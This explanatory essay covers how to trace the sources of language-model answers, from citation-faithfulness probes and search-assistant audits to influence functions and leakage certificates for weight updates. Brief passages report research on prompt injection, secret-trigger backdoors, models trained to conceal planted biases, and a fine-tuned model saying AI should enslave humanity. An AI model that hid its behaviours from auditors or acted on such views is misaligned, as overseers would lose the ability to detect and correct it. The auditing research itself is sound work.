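*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The paper illustrates the difference between correctness and faithfulness with a question about the capital of Germany. The search returns two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. Nearly every language model learned the answer in training, so it can write "Berlin" from its weights and then cite a document that contains the word.

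A careful reader will notice if the model attaches the document about nightlife to its answer, but if it attaches the one about the capital, the output is identical to a faithful model's. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

The Velmora operator could easily run into this problem after fine-tuning the model on the store's contents. The assistant may then produce Osei's name from its weights and cite the report because the report matches the answer.

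### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues also devised a test for post-rationalisation. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights built to answer with citations, and had it answer real search questions from five retrieved passages. They then copied a short phrase, usually two to four tokens, from a cited answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" does not support an answer on its own, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore it.

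When the phrase was planted in a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. The figure was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, and there is no comparison with what the model would have cited without the planted phrase.

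Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, gave it five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. For each cited sentence, their program picked the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited. It then asked the model the same question again, found the new sentence that best matched the old one, and checked whether that sentence now cited the altered passage.

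In one case the question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The control for this version of the probe removes the four planted words, which restores the original prompt exactly. The model always picks the most likely next token here, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control rate is therefore zero, and any change in citation is due to the planted words. The citation moved for 52 of 371 sentences (14.0%) on Natural Questions, 29 of 319 (9.1%) on QAMPARI, 64 of 433 (14.8%) on HAGRID and 25 of 864 (2.9%) on RAGTruth. The first three question sets draw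 on Wikipedia and RAGTruth on other web text. RAGTruth's answers are also longer, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its lower rate.

The comparison mattered more when the words went into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. If the scorer counted any citation of that passage, the rate was 79% to 90%, but it was 100% without the planted words because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited. Counting only the matching sentence lowered the rate to between 11% and 20%. Khan and Bhuyan also found that the four words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers when nobody had planted them, so their appearance doesn't show that the planting had an effect.

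Their figures and the earlier 57% come from different models and different scoring rules. The drop is not evidence that citing has improved.

### Whether rewarding correct answers helps

Developers now train search agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer matches a reference. Khan and Bhuyan ran the same probe on three such agents, all trained from one Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of sentences whose citation followed the planted words.

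| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Only one of the twelve differences from the base model is statistically clear, and in that case, R-Search on RAGTruth, the result is worse than the base model's. Training brings no clear improvement because the reward depends on the answer, or for R-Search partly on the search steps, so an agent loses no reward for attaching the wrong marker.

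The experiment could reliably detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. It also stopped the agents from searching for themselves, which they had been trained to do. That may be why Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. An agent that chose its own passages might cite them differently. Khan and Bhuyan suggest making the probe part of the reward and penalizing the agent when its citation follows the planted words.

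### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based sets as unfaithful. Their experiment supports something narrower.

In the Ledger case, the citation of the cartoon poorly explains where the answer came from, since the model had given the same answer before the four words were there. But the second run is weak evidence about the first. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article both times and then chosen a marker by matching words. In that case, the original citation would be faithful, and only the way the model picks its markers would be fragile. The probe doesn't test this, because it never removes the article about Ledger to see whether the model still names him.

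Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise another objection. After planting, the passage does contain some of the sentence's words, and the prompt told the model to use only the passages, so citing the altered passage could count as following instructions. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies.

A citation that stays put is also weak evidence that the answer came from the cited passage. A model could answer everything from its weights, attach the best supporting passage each time and pass the probe perfectly. The 14% is best understood as the share of sentences whose citation can be moved by pasting in four words. That is a serious weakness because readers use citations as evidence, but the figure does not estimate how many answers came from somewhere other than the cited passage.

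### How one model decides to cite

Experiments on a model's internal values give some support to the idea that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B short factual questions, each once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how far this moved the model towards starting a citation, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the other run's behaviour fully restored).

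One document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the question asked for Uganda's capital. Early in the calculation, the model in effect marked "Uganda" in the question as a name that had already appeared in the document. Copying the internal values at that word from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both. Later layers combined this marking with other signals. Disrupting one attention component in the middle of the model removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could produce a citation alone. The values at the answer word were not among the strongest influences, which is odd if the citation is meant to report where the answer came from.

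Van Dort and Heuss then multiplied the outputs of the components they had found by 1.2. This restored over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out and hardly affected the accuracy of its answers. Multiplying the outputs of a smaller set by 0.6 removed nine of 13 citations the model should not have given.

The researchers conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow matching of names. Their test favors this conclusion because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to identify the relevant ones. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would have been a harder test. The researchers also didn't map how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much citing and answering overlap. They studied only one fairly small model.

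### Citations in deployed search assistants

Outsiders can open the links a commercial model cites, even though they can't copy values into the model. Invented links have become rare. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also put 1,000 prompts directly to the companies' models. They found that only 1% to 2% of the cited addresses were made up.

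A bigger problem is that cited pages don't always support the claims they are cited for. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the summaries that Google shows above its search results, using trending searches from March and April 2026. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each with the pages its summary cited. The model found no support for 11.0% of the claims. Most of these weren't mentioned on any cited page, but some, amounting to 2.7% of all claims, contradicted one. The researchers hadn't collected pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim marked unsupported in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

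A later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much worse results. The researchers put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One summary included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

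Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of claims in the health summaries they checked, but the two audits differed in ways that may explain the gap. Agnoli and colleagues used far longer questions, averaging 44 words, from a test written for chatbots. Their standard was probably stricter too, because they looked for support in the pages attached to each statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted it from any page cited in the summary. Agnoli and colleagues' checking program was also stricter than human readers, so they adjusted their figure upwards from 47.1%. Neither figure is a general error rate for Google, and an auditor who quotes one should state the standard used.

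Amani and colleagues' results show how much the share of supported claims depends on which pages count as support. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. A page cited elsewhere in the answer supported some of the other claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the search returned. These claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy. On ChatGPT they averaged 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation.

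An uncited page that supports a claim may not be its source, since the page may only agree with what the model already had in its weights. The same caution applies to research programs that pass notes from one model to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a note whose figures were available in several of the documents supplied, but which cited only an OECD report that doesn't support them. The final report repeated both the figures and the bad citation, so comparing it with the note would not have revealed the error.

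In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues graded the summaries against criteria written by doctors and found no relation between how well the citations supported a summary and how accurate and complete it was. Summaries with no citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%. One would expect this if the model often answered from its weights, but the cited pages may also have been out of date or incomplete. The researchers note that separating these explanations would require running the same model without its search.

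### Removing passages to see what changes

An operator who has the prompt can test whether a passage contributed to an answer by removing the passage and measuring whether the answer becomes less likely. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this systematically. It divides the text in the prompt into sources, usually sentences, and repeatedly removes a random selection of them. Each time, it records the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the original answer with those sources missing, without generating a new answer.

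Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line, so the method converts each one to a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It then fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \cdots + w_dv_d$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ was in the prompt and 0 if it wasn't. The weight $w_i$ is the score for source $i$. (These are weights in the fitted equation and have nothing to do with the model's own.) The fitting procedure, called Lasso, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sources.

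Suppose the Velmora prompt contained the Osei report, the old profile of Helen Marsh and an article about freight rates. Five runs might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Osei report | Marsh profile | Freight rates | Probability of "Daniel Osei" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | In | In | 0.731 | 1 |
| In | Out | In | 0.881 | 2 |
| In | In | Out | 0.731 | 1 |
| Out | In | In | 0.007 | −5 |
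| Out | Out | In | 0.018 | −4 |

Without the penalty, the fit gives the report a weight of 6, the profile −1 and the freight article 0, with $b = -4$. The report produced the answer, the profile made it slightly less likely and the freight article had no effect. If the assistant cited the report, the citation was faithful. If the model's weights had already contained Osei's name, the name's probability would have stayed high in every row and the report's score would have been near zero.

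The method also works on real prompts, which are longer. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough, whereas removing each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. With 32 removals, their method matched or beat the alternatives, which included measuring how much attention the model paid to each sentence and how similar each sentence was to the answer. It also ranked hostile instructions planted in a document as the most influential source over 95% of the time.

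*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute needed for one-at-a-time removal, partly by measuring the effect on a smaller stand-in model. Smaller stand-ins gave scores less faithful to the model under study, so an auditor who needs evidence about a particular deployment should run the removals on the deployed model itself.

Duplicates can mislead both approaches. Suppose the prompt contains the Osei report and a reprint of it, and the logit is 2 with either or both of them and −4 with neither. Removing one at a time changes nothing, so each appears to have had no effect. Random removal does better because it sometimes removes both, and a straight-line fit over the four combinations gives each a weight of 3. But an operator who sees that weight might still expect deleting only the original report to change the answer, and it would not.

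The tests also require the model's probability for a chosen answer, which a chat website doesn't show its users. The operator can get it, provided the answer log holds the exact prompt and the old model is still available.

### When an edit memory supplied the answer

An edit memory makes tracing simpler because the software has to check whether an entry applies before the answer appears. If the software logs the result, a reviewer doesn't have to infer from the answer's wording whether an entry was used.

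The log is evidence of different things in different designs. In SERAC, a fired entry means that the small second model wrote the answer with that correction in its input, though the model could still have misread the correction or drawn on its own weights. In GRACE, a fired entry means that the software inserted a particular vector. If several corrections share that entry, a reader can't tell them apart from the log.

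The log also doesn't show whether the entry changed the answer. The main model might have named Osei without it, if somebody had fine-tuned the model on the report. To check, the operator switches off the entry and asks the question again, ensuring that no neighbouring entry fires in its place. If the answer changes back to Marsh, that confirms the entry was the cause.

### Tracing trained-in knowledge with influence functions

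A weight edit or a retraining run leaves no passage to remove or entry to log, but the operator can still put the question to the checkpoints from before and after the update. If the old one answers Marsh and the new one answers Osei, the update caused the change. That is enough to trace a single weight edit. But a retraining run may contain 40,000 documents, and the comparison doesn't show which of them changed the answer.

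The direct test would be to train again without one document and compare the results, but it takes a new training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the outcome from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(\theta, z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta, z)$$

Here $z$ is the training document, $z'$ is the question with its answer, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss $L$ is the model's error on a text, and $\nabla L$ is its gradient. $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the current weights. A large positive score means removing the document should make the answer less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the estimated change in loss.

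A model with one weight shows the calculation. It outputs that weight as its prediction, and training on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 sets it to their average, 3. The loss on a number is half the squared distance from the weight, so $H$ is 1. The influence of the 6 on the loss for a test value of 5 is therefore the product of the two gradients, $3-6=-3$ and $3-5=-2$, which is 6. Dividing by the three training numbers gives an estimated rise in loss of 2 if the 6 is removed. Actually retraining without the 6 lowers the weight to 1.5 and raises the loss from 2 to 6.125, a rise of 4.125. The estimate has the right sign but is less than half the true rise, because the method assumes a small change and the 6 is a third of the data. Removing one document among millions is a much smaller change, so the approximation would be much closer if real models behaved like this one.

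Influence functions are informative, but they don't quite predict what fresh training without a document would produce. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop earlier. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, explains that in neural networks the formula instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly how the trained model would shift if someone nudged it away from one document while keeping its other behaviour close to what it was.

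Even the exact answer can be misleading, because the effect of one document can be too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs. Also, if many articles repeated the Osei story, removing any one of them might change nothing.

### Testing influence functions

The method's computing and storage requirements limit how widely it can be used. The gradient of one document contains a number for every weight, so it can take up as much space as a whole checkpoint. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and approximate $H$, but they still need at least one pass over the training data they want to score. Sindlinger and colleagues used GPT-2-type models, which are tiny by current standards, and still found that scoring all the data took too much computation, so they used samples of five million sentences.

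Their test is stricter than most earlier ones because they compared a model trained on a full set of texts with one retrained without the examples that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept the questions that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, which is good evidence that the missing examples had taught the answer. Then they checked whether three versions of the method ranked the removed examples highly. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact, and their relevance varied with the task, the size of the model and the version of the method.

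Earlier work on facts, which Sindlinger and colleagues review, is less encouraging. In tests on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that the 500 highest-scoring documents included one supporting the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that BM25, an ordinary search method that ranks documents by shared words, was better at finding documents that stated a fact.

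These results don't settle whether influence functions fail, because a document can help cause an answer without stating it. Articles announcing other companies' appointments may have taught the model to complete "the chief executive of" with a person's name, and they could rank above the Osei report for that reason. That ranking would be an error in a search for supporting documents, but it might be correct as a description of causes. The only way to find out is to retrain the model, which almost nobody can afford to do with a large one. In the Velmora case, the operator could use the scores to choose which documents to read, but the scores would be weak grounds for telling a newspaper that its article caused the mistake.

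### Matching the answer's words with the training text

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, matches the wording of an answer to the training text but does not trace what caused the answer. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows the documents that contain them. An index built in advance lets it search trillions of tokens within seconds, without calculating any gradients. Building and storing that index takes most of the resources.

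A match shows that the model's training text contained those words, but not that the model learned the answer from that document, since a common sentence may occur in thousands of documents. A document can also be a source without matching, because it may word the fact differently. If the newspaper wrote that Velmora's board "has picked Daniel Osei to lead the company", the assistant's sentence about its chief executive shares little with the report beyond the name. The model could learn the fact from ten such articles without exact matching finding any of them.

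Both methods require the training text, and influence functions also require the weights. The companies behind the leading models publish neither. An investor who gets a wrong answer from such a model can search the web for the same words and may find the original newspaper report, but can't tell whether the model was trained on it. The developer could run the search and report the result, but the investor would have to trust that the developer had searched everything because, as the forging argument showed, no one can prove from the weights which documents the model was trained on.

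### The four routes compared

The table assumes that the operator kept the answer log and the earlier checkpoints.

| Where the correction is | Best test for one answer | What a positive result establishes | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | Remove passages from the logged prompt and measure the answer's probability | The passage made the answer more likely | The prompt, and a way to run the model and read its probabilities |
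| Edit memory | Find the entry that fired, switch it off and ask again | The entry changed the answer | The log, the memory and the model |
| Weight edit | Ask the checkpoints from before and after the edit | The edit changed the answer | Both checkpoints |
| Retraining | Ask both checkpoints, then rank the documents by influence or shared words | The run changed the answer; the ranking gives likely documents | Both checkpoints and the training text |

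A retrieval store's clearest advantage is in identifying which document was responsible for an answer. Removing a passage and asking the question again tests its effect directly on the deployed model, and takes seconds. The same test for a training document requires another training run without that document.

When a correction is in two places, removing one at a time can wrongly suggest that neither is the source of the answer. Suppose the Osei report is in the store and the operator has also fine-tuned the model on it. The model still answers Osei if the operator only removes the report, or only goes back to the old checkpoint and leaves the report in the prompt. It answers Helen Marsh only when the operator makes both changes. The operator therefore has to test all four combinations of checkpoint and report before deciding what to delete.

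## Finding out what else a weight update changed

Asking the checkpoints from before and after an update the same question shows whether the update changed that answer, but not whether it changed the answers to questions the operator didn't ask. If the Osei correction went into the weights, it may also have altered what the assistant tells investors about other companies or about dividend tax. Even a complete change record can't rule this out, because it lists only what went into the model, not the effects on the model's answers.

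### Why the training text is a poor guide

In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 news articles to follow a new office rule that science and technology news should be filed under Business. Both models learned the rule, but they also changed 22% and 31% of their answers to multiple-choice questions unrelated to sorting news.

In the training questions, Business was always option C and Science/Technology was always option D. More than four-fifths of the changed answers to unrelated questions moved to C, so the models had partly learned to prefer a letter. A reviewer could have read all 2,000 articles without suspecting this. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, the models still changed 8% and 11% of the unrelated answers.

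Usama and Qadir also tried to predict which unrelated answers an update would change. They asked a language model whether each question fell within the update's description, and they measured how similar each question was to the training text. Both methods were about as accurate as guessing. For the medical and legal updates they also tested, a much better predictor was how narrowly the old model had preferred its answer, since near-ties change most easily. A short trial run of the training was usually a good predictor too.

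ROME's formula doesn't solve this either, because whether a shift at the edited layer changes an answer depends on all the layers after it.

Side effects can also be more serious than a wrong multiple-choice answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the model then said, for example, that AI should enslave humanity.

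### Declaring the scope before training

Usama and Qadir propose that the developer commit in advance to where an update will act. Before training, the developer writes down which queries the update should affect, a region they call a declared change envelope, and publishes a hash of that description. For the Osei correction, it might be "questions about who leads Velmora Freight". After training, the operator runs the old and new models on the same real queries. The leakage is the share of queries outside the envelope $E$ on which the two models decide differently:

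$$\lambda = P\big(d_{\text{new}}(x) \ne d_{\text{old}}(x) \mid x \notin E\big)$$

Here $d(x)$ is the model's decision on query $x$, such as the option it picks. The test only compares the two models with each other, so it doesn't require correct answers and is practical for unlabelled live queries. For the same reason, an accidental improvement outside the envelope counts as leakage.

Publishing a hash of the envelope, the set of queries whose answers the update may change, prevents the developer from redrawing it later to include whatever changed. The developer could still declare an envelope wide enough to include everything, so it also has to report what share of all queries the envelope covers. Regulators have begun to accept changes that a company declared in advance, which makes this evidence more useful.

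A limit on the total amount of change would be simpler, but it would reject good updates. If the envelope covers a share $m$ of queries and the update changes a share $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ of the decisions inside it, the total is

$$m\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\lambda$$

News sorting made up 8.9% of Usama and Qadir's queries, and the new rule changed 23.7% of Qwen's decisions on those queries. These changes alone amount to 2.1% of all decisions, so the update would have exceeded a 2% limit even with no leakage.

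### How far ordinary updates leak

The researchers tested the news rule and two other LoRA updates, one on medical questions and one on legal questions, with queries from eleven subject areas. The results come from one training run per update.

| Update | Queries in scope (%) | Leakage, Qwen (%) | Leakage, Llama (%) | Changed decisions in scope, Qwen (%) | Changed decisions in scope, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
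| Medicine | 18.4 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| Law | 11.1 | 9.5 | 15.6 | 24.0 | 22.3 |
| News rule | 8.9 | 21.8 | 30.5 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| None (different batch size) | – | 0.7 | 0.9 | – | – |

Across all the runs, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions these updates changed were in scope. The last row shows how often an unchanged model's decisions change when the server groups queries differently, and no test of this kind can certify leakage below that level. Leakage also occurred in larger models, at about 7% for medicine and 14% to 15% for the news rule on a Qwen model with 72 billion weights.

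An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this. For the medical and legal updates, accuracy outside the scope moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, while 7% to 13% of those decisions switched between right and wrong. The medical update to Qwen, for example, raised accuracy by 1.1 points because about 4.4% of decisions became right and 3.3% became wrong. The news rule was easier to catch, since it lowered accuracy outside its scope by about 11 points.

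Usama and Qadir found the same pattern in ten public fine-tunes by other developers. Between 6% and 14% of decisions differed from the base model's, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. For a Russian-language version of Llama, 14% of decisions on English questions differed.

### Working out a certificate

A measured leakage rate comes from a sample, so the operator needs a way to say how high the true rate could be. Suppose the Velmora operator wants to certify leakage below 5%, with at most a 5% chance of certifying an update that leaks more. The operator draws queries at random from outside the envelope, puts each to both checkpoints, and counts the changed decisions. After $t$ queries with $S$ changes, Usama and Qadir's test calculates

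$$M_t(p)=\frac{B(1+S,\;1+t-S)}{p^{S}(1-p)^{t-S}}$$

The denominator is the probability of the observed results if the leakage rate is $p$. The numerator, a beta function, is the average probability of those results if every leakage rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely (the Beta(1,1) distribution). A large ratio means that a leakage rate of $p$ fits the results poorly. Certifying with a 5% error rate requires a ratio of at least $1/0.05 = 20$ at $p = 0.05$.

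If no decision changes, the numerator is $1/(t+1)$. After 158 queries,

$$M_{158}(0.05)=\frac{1}{159\times 0.95^{158}}\approx 20.8$$

so the operator can stop and issue the certificate. After 157 queries the ratio is 19.9, which is just too low. One changed decision along the way raises the requirement to 210 queries.

The usual calculation for a fixed sample needs only 59 unchanged answers for the same claim, but the operator has to choose that number beforehand. Someone who recalculates as the results come in and stops at the first pass will certify too many bad updates. In a simulation with a 2% limit, Usama and Qadir found that checking a standard bound after every five queries passed 33% of updates whose true leakage was exactly 2%. Their test, which needs more queries but lets the operator stop at any time, passed 0.05%.

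Choosing among several candidate updates also requires more queries. An operator who tests four and deploys the best has to divide the 5% error among them, so each ratio must reach 80, which takes 188 queries without a difference. Even an unchanged model can fail to produce such a run. Qwen disagrees with itself on 0.7% of queries, so without any update it has only about a one in three chance of getting through 158 queries without a difference.

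The certificate applies to the mix of queries the operator sampled. If investors start asking about a new subject next month, it doesn't cover those questions.

### Anchoring the new model to the old one

None of the plain medical, legal or news updates could earn a 5% certificate. Usama and Qadir got much better results by adding a second term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

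The first term trains the model on the update. The second penalises the new model when its probabilities on ordinary, unlabelled queries differ from the old model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures this difference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With $\beta = 1$, leakage from the news rule fell from 21.8% to 1.6% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 2.7% on Llama. Medical leakage fell to 3.3% on Qwen and 5.2% on Llama, and legal leakage to 2.2% and 3.1%. With a stronger penalty where needed, all six updates received a 5% certificate after 200 to 1,750 queries. The results held on about 12,000 held-out queries.

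This approach targets divergence on out-of-scope queries, which correlated strongly with leakage across 256 trained models (rank correlation 0.94). More familiar precautions were less effective. Applying only a quarter of an update's weight change, for example, reduced leakage to between 4.4% and 7.5% but cut the news rule's intended effect by about half.

Anchoring left the news rule intact, but Qwen kept only part of its small improvement in medicine, 1.5 to 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Anchoring also did not reliably bring a Mistral model below 5%. The anchor queries had to have the same format as the queries the operator wanted to protect, and penalising changes on general chat text barely helped.

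Anchoring trains the same letter choices that the test checks, so the model might have learned only to pass the test. To check this, the researchers had the anchored models write out their answers to the same kind of question. Between 1.6% and 3.4% of the written answers changed, only slightly more than the letters did.

### Edited facts and their neighbours

Usama and Qadir's updates also included 400 false facts from CounterFact. Fine-tuning on these alone changed 98% of Qwen's out-of-scope decisions and 81% of Llama's. Every training question required an answer the model would originally have rejected, so it learned to avoid the answers it would originally have chosen. Qwen's accuracy outside the scope fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from random guessing. Adding 400 true facts to the training data reduced leakage to 12% on Qwen and 32% on Llama.

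Weight edits leaked less. When MEMIT and AlphaEdit inserted the same 400 facts in one batch, they leaked 2.4% to 3.6% on Qwen, low enough for a 5% certificate, but 7.7% to 18.2% on Llama. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a method with a good record on one model will be safe on another.

The facts also revealed a weakness in the certificate. When the researchers anchored the training on false facts alone, overall leakage fell to 5.3% on Qwen and 7.3% on Llama. But the training still unintentionally changed about 90% of decisions about neighbouring subjects, which were too few to raise the average much. MEMIT changed only 4% of these neighbouring decisions on Qwen and 13% to 16% on Llama.

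The same could happen to answers about Velmora's competitors. If 2% of investors' questions are about other shipping companies, an update that changes every one of those answers adds only two percentage points to the leakage and could still pass at 5%. The operator should declare such a group separately and certify it on its own.

### When the answer is a paragraph

Everything so far concerns short decisions that a program can compare. Usama and Qadir also gave the models 2,000 open-ended chat prompts and had a larger model judge whether the substance of each response had changed. Running the unchanged model with a different batch size altered 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's. Plain updates altered 40% to 51%, and anchored ones 23% to 36%. No update qualified for even a 10% certificate, nor did the original model when compared with itself.

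This method therefore can't be used for an assistant that writes investors a page about each company. The operator could still extract specific decisions from the pages, such as the name given for the chief executive, and compare those. Usama and Qadir suggest that software that gives the same result at any batch size would also help.

Another option is to describe the changes instead of counting them. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) do this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They give groups of related prompts to a model before and after an update. A language model reads some of the paired responses and proposes a difference, for example that the new model hedges more. Another model then scores unseen responses for how well they fit that description, without being told which model wrote them. The method keeps a description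 only if the scores separate the old model from the new one better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

When the researchers secretly gave a model one of 36 personas, the method found it every time, even from prompts about other subjects. They then compared a model with a knowledge-edited version of it. On prompts about personality and opinions, an average of 41 of the 135 proposed differences passed the test, but they were faint. Given one response from each model, the scorer would have ranked them correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is good for finding changes in tone that no benchmark covers, but it can't set a limit on the changes it missed.

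### Making a model describe its own update

These tests depend on asking the right questions. Several research groups have tried to identify what changed by examining the model itself, which might uncover effects that no test question would reveal.

Goel, Kim and colleagues introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). They made thousands of small LoRA updates to one model, each with a known effect. They then trained a single extra LoRA adapter that could be attached to any of the updated models to make it correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" The adapter is meant to make a model describe any update, including ones that weren't used to train the adapter.

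In the first experiment, each update made the model bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. A behavioural test without the code would almost certainly have missed the topic. The adapter was trained on 4,660 of these updates and then described 100 new ones. A language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, and on Qwen3-4B they averaged 4.76. The updated model's answers when asked directly scored 1.21, and guesses based on its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

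In the second experiment, each update taught the model 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and a new adapter had to recover the headline. Its average score was 4.22. Neither adapter worked on the other kind of update. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news updates and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as simply asking the model. An auditor would therefore have to know roughly what kind of change to expect before choosing an adapter. An adapter trained to report the secret codes also failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models.

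In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results with a larger model and more varied training examples. They tested their adapter on 56 models, each with a behaviour it had learned not to admit. An automated investigator using the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours within ten guesses, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With the adapter, models also reported behaviours they didn't have, particularly when they had none of the kind it was meant to detect. These reports are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but they are a reason to test the model further.

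A successful adapter applied to the Velmora assistant would probably produce the statement that Daniel Osei had become chief executive, which the operator already knows. Side effects are harder to describe because no training document states them.

### Comparing the scores of unlikely words

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores, called logits, that the old and new models give to every possible next token. Logits can reveal a change too small to affect what the model writes. For example, after the text "She opened the window and", the old model might give "freight" a logit of −4 and the new one −1. Neither would write "freight" there, but the rise of 3 suggests that the update had something to do with freight.

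For each token $v$ and text $x$, the method calculates

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the score. With the recommended settings, it does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts, notes the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, and lists the ones that appear most often. The operator needs both models' scores but doesn't have to train anything.

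Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted biases. The model had then been trained not to disclose them. The biases were false beliefs about what scoring programs reward, for instance that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. "Chocolate" was near the top of the list of tokens the method produced, and other tokens matched at least a third of the 52 biases. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter got the same kind of model to disclose 16 of the 52, or 31%.

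An admission states the bias, while a token only suggests its subject. Kocher and colleagues could match "math" and "population" to biases because they had the full list of biases, but an auditor without it would have to work out what the model does with those words. The choice of text also affects the result. A bias about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

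### Whether the test models are too easy

Researchers usually make test models with known changes by training a model on a single narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns that this may make the test models unrealistically easy to interpret. The researchers measured the difference between the old and new models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally, and averaged it over the first few words of random web text. These averages alone were enough to reveal what the new model had been trained on. When the researchers added them back into a model trained to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

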